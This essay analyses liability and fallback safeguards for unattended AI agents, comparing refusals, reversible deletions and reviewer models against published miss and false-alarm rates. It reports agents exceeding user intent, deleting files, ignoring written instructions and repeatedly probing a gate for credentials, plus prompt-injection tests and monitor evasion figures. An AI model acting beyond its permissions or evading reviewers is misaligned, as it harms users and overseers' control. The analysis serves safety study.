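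Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging equipment that the law requires. Even after disclosure, the technology may be so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage. The court must then presume either one if it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

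In a case like the photo shop's under the new rules, the customers could point to the update and the deletion that followed it, and ask the court to order the vendor to disclose its tests of version 4.2. If the vendor disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the agent was defective, and the vendor would have to prove otherwise.

However, Article 9 covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. The directive gives people three years to sue after they discover the damage, the defect and who the manufacturer is, but a manufacturer that erased its logs after six months would have no logs left to disclose. It might then avoid the presumption that applies when a manufacturer withholds evidence, and customers would have to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

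### Does logging mainly protect the operator?

Critics can object that logging protects operators more than victims. Operators choose what to record, keep the file and can produce it when it helps their case. A shop that followed the manual can use its logs to prove it, but a customer who believes the shop ignored the manual needs those same logs to prove it. The AI Act lets regulators demand logs from providers, but its logging rules give an injured person no right to read them.

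A log can also shift blame onto staff. It may show that an employee's account added the skip-permissions flag, but it probably won't show that the owner had told the employee to keep the job from stalling. That employee could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

The objection is largely right about logs that a company keeps voluntarily and shows to nobody. It is weaker where someone outside the company holds the latest hash, because the shop could not produce record 5 against the vendor and delete record 3 unnoticed. Customers may also be able to ask for some information without suing. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right under data protection law to know when and why a company consulted their personal data, though not usually which employee did it. The shop's customers could argue that this right extends to an agent that deleted their photographs.

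If logs become easier to obtain, companies may keep less of them for fear that they will be used as evidence against them. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve electronic evidence generally begins only when a party can foresee a lawsuit. A judge can tell the jury to assume that lost records were unfavourable to a party only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. This rule does not apply to a vendor that never logged anything, because no records were lost.

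Suppose customers could never win without a log, and a good log would prove the vendor at fault in half of all cases like the photo shop's. A vendor with no log would pay nothing, while one with a log would pay an average of 300,000 euros per case. If courts instead presumed fault whenever a required log was missing, a vendor without one would normally pay the full 600,000 euros, and keeping a log would save it an average of 300,000 euros per case. This presumption should apply to whoever controlled the log. If the agent ran on the vendor's servers, that would be the vendor, and the shop should not have to pay for its supplier's failure to keep records.

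## Whether a fallback can replace human judgment

If an agent wrongly deletes photo albums at three in the morning, a log can show later what went wrong, but the albums are already gone. When nobody is awake to approve a deletion, protection depends on the fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of asking a person. A person who reads a request can apply knowledge of the case, stop the agent, authorize the risk, and answer questions afterwards. Fallbacks differ in which of these functions they cover and in how they tend to fail.

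### Refusing, setting aside and stopping

A default refusal can stop the agent in place of a human. It also avoids the question of authority, because nobody takes the risk of the deletion, and the owner who left the default in place can answer for the refusal. But it adds no knowledge about the request, because the software refuses good and bad requests alike.

Whether a fallback can replace human judgment depends largely on what the agent does after a refusal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe typical use of Codex inside OpenAI, where the reviewer model denied seven out of 10,000 actions. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. In an unattended run, nobody would be there to answer those three questions. An agent may also keep trying. *Markdown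 Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test run in which a fixed gate refused an agent seven times, and the agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried. The gate held, but a refusal protects what the agent is trying to reach only if the other routes to it are closed too.

The software can instead set the request aside, notify someone and let the agent continue with other work. This restores all four contributions, but several hours late. Codex and Claude Code already do something similar in interactive sessions. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps up to ten recent denials, and a user can approve one for a single retry of that exact action. Claude Code also keeps a list of blocked actions, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the list omits any action on which the reviewer reached no verdict, so someone relying on the list would never learn of those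 actions.

Setting a request aside usually fails because nobody reads the notification, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails. The facts can also change overnight. If an agent lists abandoned uploads at three in the morning, the owner of a listed album may open it at eight, so the agent should rebuild the list before an employee approves it.

Stopping the whole run is a stronger measure, meant for an agent that persists despite refusals. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's auto mode ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. The run now continues without the blocked action, so an operator who relied on that report would be wrong to expect it to stop.

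An agent can stop too readily. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a run with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so ending the run at the first block would ruin more than half of such jobs.

A sudden stop can also do damage. A driverless car can often pull over, but an agent may have no safe way to stop. Suppose the shop's agent is moving albums to a new storage company and stops after deleting the old copies but before recording where the new ones are. The photographs still exist, but customers can't open them. Databases avoid this with transactions, groups of steps that either all take effect or none do. An agent working across several companies' systems usually has no such guarantee.

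### Limits and rules set in advance

An operator can limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents contact only approved websites without asking for permission and controls how they log in, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Limits like these carry the owner's authority because the owner decides beforehand how much the agent may put at risk and can be asked about it later.

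Limits on an agent's permissions fail when the job itself needs the dangerous permission, as when a clean-up agent has to be able to delete files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to tidy a small folder. It deletes the rubbish along with an old settings file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Limiting which folders the agent could touch would not have helped, because the file was in the folder it was supposed to tidy.

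Fixed rules are finer-grained because they test each action. The photo shop could refuse any deletion that includes an album opened in the past year. If customers open their albums at random about once a year, about 63 per cent of albums will have been opened in that time. A mistaken list covering 4,000 customers would almost certainly include a recently opened album, so the rule would block it. But the rule would allow about 37 per cent of mistaken deletions of a single album.

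The percentages also don't show that the rule and the agent can fail for the same reason. If wrong dates in the shop's records led the agent to choose the wrong albums, the rule would also rely on those dates. A limit on the number of customers affected doesn't depend on dates, so the shop is safer with both rules. Neither rule can account for anything the owner didn't know when writing it, such as a phone call that week about a wedding album.

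It also matters whether software enforces the rule or the agent only reads it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compared a gate with a file of written instructions. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. With no gate and neutral instructions, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Those numbers are small, and the study's preset analysis was inconclusive. The incidents are stronger evidence for the gate, since Replit's agent had instructions and ignored them.

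### Making deletions reversible

When an action is reversible, people who had no chance to stop it can still undo it. The holding area works because customers know which albums they want, which no employee does, and will complain when one is missing. It fails if nobody notices within thirty days, or if the action has effects that nobody can reverse.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of undoing harm. In 102 of their tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a program that destroyed a file. YoloFS, an existing system, lets the agent act, then shows it a summary of the changed files so that it can restore them. The agent restored something in 66 of the 102 runs. In the other 36 it restored nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

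On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred 21.2 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 19.7 per cent with no protection. The difference could easily be due to chance, but Wu and colleagues point to a real limit, which is that an agent cannot take back a password it has sent to someone.

Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection, gives a separate model a report of what changed, and keeps or discards the result before the change becomes permanent. Harm fell to 7.8 per cent of the 102 tasks, and Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0 per cent of a matching set in which the program was harmless. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless set. So most of the gain in telling harmful programs from harmless ones came from seeing their effects, and a more suspicious reviewer would not have achieved it.

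The storage company would have to offer the snapshot, because the shop's albums are on that company's servers. If the shop installed Caper itself, discarding a local copy would not bring the albums back.

### How often a second model is wrong

Unlike a fixed rule, a second model can consider the particular request, so it can provide a chance to stop the action and perhaps some knowledge. Its value depends on how many harmful actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, and those figures vary greatly from test to test.

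#### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported in its March account that it had tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions. In 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company.

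The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 cases but raised false alarms on 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the harmful actions through. Anthropic chose that balance for coding, where false alarms would interrupt work throughout the day. A business that deletes the only copies of customers' files might prefer the first stage alone.

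Fifty-two cases is also a small sample, so the true miss rate on actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Anthropic's August figures are better. In the company's experiment with planted commands, the classifier caught 89 per cent of them. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review after the classifier's would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with invented cases. The classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

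Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions on web pages and elsewhere could redirect the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

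#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex approved 99.1 per cent of requests that users had themselves approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 per cent. It caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases of agents going too far, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In tests with hostile instructions, it caught 99.3 per cent of attacks in three categories, but 90.2 per cent once the tests included destructive deletions and tampering with data. The company considers most of the extra misses too minor to matter, though a missed deletion could matter to a business such as a photo shop.

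Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers misled it. The figures also do not apply to Codex's scheduled runs under the "never" policy.

#### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates, on much harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left its limits vague. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, but even among the harmful actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3 per cent. The overall miss rate was highest on clean-up jobs, at 92.9 per cent.

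*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer versions of three products. All three reviewers missed most of the harmful actions, and there was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell harmful actions from permitted ones.

The researchers traced this mostly to unstated rules. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be cleared without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers made far fewer errors of both kinds. The agents improved even more, proposing no actions outside the stated scope in 384 new runs.

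| Test | Reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, agents going too far | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, reviewed actions only | Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
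| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

The companies' figures and the independent ones are compatible, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured everyday work and fairly recognisable dangers, while the independent tests used requests that even a careful colleague might have questioned. The last three rows are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentence from the answer key, whereas a real owner may forget a rule or state it badly.

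Stronger models did not solve the problem. With a more capable Claude model as reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model gave no verdict in the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a smaller model. It let through none of 80 forbidden requests, but it had correctly denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answer.

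### What the photo shop should choose

These rates allow a rough comparison of the shop's options. Let *p* be the chance that a request is wrong, *L* the loss if the software carries out a wrong request, and *D* the cost of refusing a harmless one. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong requests and blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones. The expected cost of each request is then:

Allow: pL

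Refuse: D

Use a reviewer: about (1 − c)pL + fD

At the shop, *p* is 0.001 and *L* is 600,000 euros, so allowing a request costs 600 euros on average. Suppose a refusal costs 20 euros in storage for files that nobody wants. Refusing is thirty times cheaper than allowing. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer beats refusal only if:

(1 − c) × 600 + 0.02 × 20 < 20

This requires *c* to be above 96.7 per cent. None of the reviewers in the table reaches that level, even with the scope stated, so the shop should keep the default refusal.

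It would also be hard to show that a reviewer had passed the threshold. To be 95 per cent confident of that, a vendor would have to plant about 90 wrong requests and the reviewer would have to catch every one. In one experiment, however, Yang and colleagues recorded a catch rate above the threshold. They gave nine models the stated scope, the results of the agent's earlier commands and the current details of each target, and together the models missed only about 1 per cent of the forbidden actions. That suggests a shop's reviewer would need to see who owns each album, when the owner last opened it, and exactly what the agent may delete.

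If deleted albums go to a holding area and can be recovered nine times in ten, the expected loss from allowing a request falls from 600 euros to 60, and the reviewer needs to catch only 67.3 per cent of errors to do better than refusing.

| Choice for each large deletion | Cost if deletion is final | Cost with a holding area |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | €600 | €60 |
| Refuse | €20 | €20 |
| Hold for an employee who catches three in four | €170 | €35 |
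| Reviewer, 17% missed, 0.4% false alarms | €102 | €10 |
| Reviewer, 54% missed, 37% false alarms | €331 | €40 |
| Reviewer, 8% missed, 2% false alarms | €48 | €5 |

The right-hand column leaves out the price of the holding area. At 1,000 euros a year, it adds 100 euros to each of ten requests, which makes refusal the cheapest choice again. The holding area makes sense if the storage company already includes it, or if each refusal costs the shop more than about 110 euros. The employee's morning check is far better than allowing everything, but it too adds a cost. The wages come to 20 euros, as much as storing the unwanted files, and the employee still misses some errors.

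The error rates used here come from coding tasks and may not carry over to photographs. The formula also holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both models rely on the same wrong date, the reviewer could miss nearly every error of that type, regardless of its published error rate.

False alarms hardly matter in this example because refusing costs so little. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, adding another reviewer to a good one prevented one wrong approval across 1,215 requests but blocked 171 legitimate ones. At 20 euros each, those refusals would cost 3,420 euros, which would be worth paying to save the albums but not to avoid wrongly refunding a 50-euro order.

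### When refusing does harm

The comparison changes when the agent's job is to prevent damage. Suppose the shop has a second agent that monitors the server where new photographs are stored temporarily before moving to permanent storage. At three in the morning, a disk begins to fail. The agent asks to copy the photographs to a spare disk and switch off the failing one. Nobody answers, and the photographs are lost by nine o'clock.

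If a wrongful refusal costs 5,000 euros on average, and the chance and size of a wrong action stay the same, allowing the action still costs 600 euros on average and is now much better than refusing it. A reviewer with Anthropic's published rates would reduce that cost to about 122 euros. A reviewer that missed 54 per cent of errors and blocked 37 per cent of harmless actions would raise it to about 2,170 euros, more than three times the cost of having no reviewer. A reviewer is better than automatic approval only if its false-alarm rate times the cost of a wrongful refusal (*fD*) is smaller than the share of errors it catches times the chance and size of a wrong action (*cpL*). Here, a reviewer that catches 83 per cent of errors must keep its false-alarm rate below 10 per cent.

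Published tests rarely measure this kind of harm. They count blocked actions, and a blocked coding command usually delays work by a few minutes. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows that avoiding false alarms can mean missing most unauthorised actions. At settings that never flagged a harmless action, two detection models missed 62.5 and 75 per cent of the unauthorised ones.

There is still a case for making refusal the default. It leaves things as they were, and an agent that acts on a false alarm could cause the very outage it was meant to prevent. A vendor that sells one product to thousands of businesses can't know which of them use it as a guard. Many people also think causing harm is worse than letting it happen.

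That last intuition can mislead. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would refuse a vaccine that could kill a child even when it lowered the child's overall risk of death. An operator who makes refusal the fallback because nobody could blame the agent for doing nothing may be making the same mistake. English negligence law seldom holds people liable for failing to prevent harm, but one exception covers those who have taken on responsibility for protecting someone. A shop that tells customers it monitors their uploads day and night may have taken on that responsibility.

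The operator should therefore answer for a harmful refusal in much the same way as for a harmful approval, because both follow from settings chosen in advance. Building designers face a similar choice with electric locks. When the power fails, a fire exit should unlock and a strongroom should stay locked, so the two doors need different locks. The shop's guard agent could have standing permission to copy files to the spare disk, which destroys nothing, but have to phone an employee for approval before switching off the old disk, even at 3 a.m. This would avoid most of the harm without relying on a model to judge an emergency.

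### Can a second model hold authority?

If a reviewer did catch 99 per cent of errors, it could know at least as much about the request as a person and stop the agent when necessary. That would not settle whether it could also authorise the risk.

One argument that a fallback can replace human judgment is that authority can be delegated. Employees routinely approve things on their employer's authority. If the photo shop's owner adopts a reviewer, sets its policy and lets its approvals take effect, those approvals seem to carry the owner's authority in the same way. The reviewer can even overrule the user. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if policy doesn't let the user authorize that type of action.

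Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) also supports this view. Roughly, Raz held that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act on your own reasons better by following their directions than by deciding for yourself. A reviewer that stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 14 per cent for people, seems to meet that test for a tired programmer.

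But this gives the programmer a reason to obey when the reviewer refuses. It doesn't show that the reviewer has the authority to accept a risk to 4,000 other people's photographs. The owner can't waive the customers' claims, so the owner can't give the reviewer the power to waive them. OpenAI makes a related point when it describes its own product as a change of reviewer and "not a permission grant".

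A model can also recognise valid authority without having it, just as a bank clerk can be good at checking signatures without being entitled to spend the customers' money. Jing and colleagues tested whether models could tell valid permission from permission that had expired, had been withdrawn or belonged to someone else, while the action stayed the same. Two models judged all 160 cases correctly.

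Reviewers sometimes go further than their instructions allow. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised, meaning that the user had probably not given permission. It blocked all of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects looked small or reversible. Anthropic reports a different lapse in its classifier, which usually identified the danger in the actions it failed to block but treated something the user had said as consent to more than it covered.

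The delegation argument therefore holds only when a model applies permission that the owner has given, in which case the owner is bound by the result. The model cannot create permission, and current reviewers do not reliably notice where permission ends.

### Can a second model be answerable?

An automated reviewer can at least give reasons for its denials. Codex's returns a rationale with each one, and Claude Code's usually names the rule that the action broke. Investigators can also give the model the same request again, change one detail and see whether the verdict changes. They can't do this with a human witness, because an employee who remembers the disaster can't judge the request afresh. If the reviewer proves unreliable, the vendor can retrain or replace it, which is a kind of consequence for its errors.

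However, a single rerun may not show why the reviewer approved the albums' deletion the first time. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's reviewer in three parts of their study, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Any explanation a reviewer writes after its decision has the same weaknesses as an agent's account of its own conduct.

The deeper objection is that, on Bovens's definition, whoever answers for a decision must explain it and may also face consequences. The reviewer has no money to pay the customers and no job to lose, and when the vendor retrains it, the vendor is changing its own product. The law could give models duties, as the Institute for Law & AI proposes, but a company would still pay when a model broke them.

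The customers would want to know why the shop let a model approve the deletion of their only copies, what error rate the vendor had told it to expect, and why it preferred that risk to a refusal costing 20 euros. Only the shop's owner and the vendor, not the reviewer, can answer those questions, and both could have done so before the agent ran.
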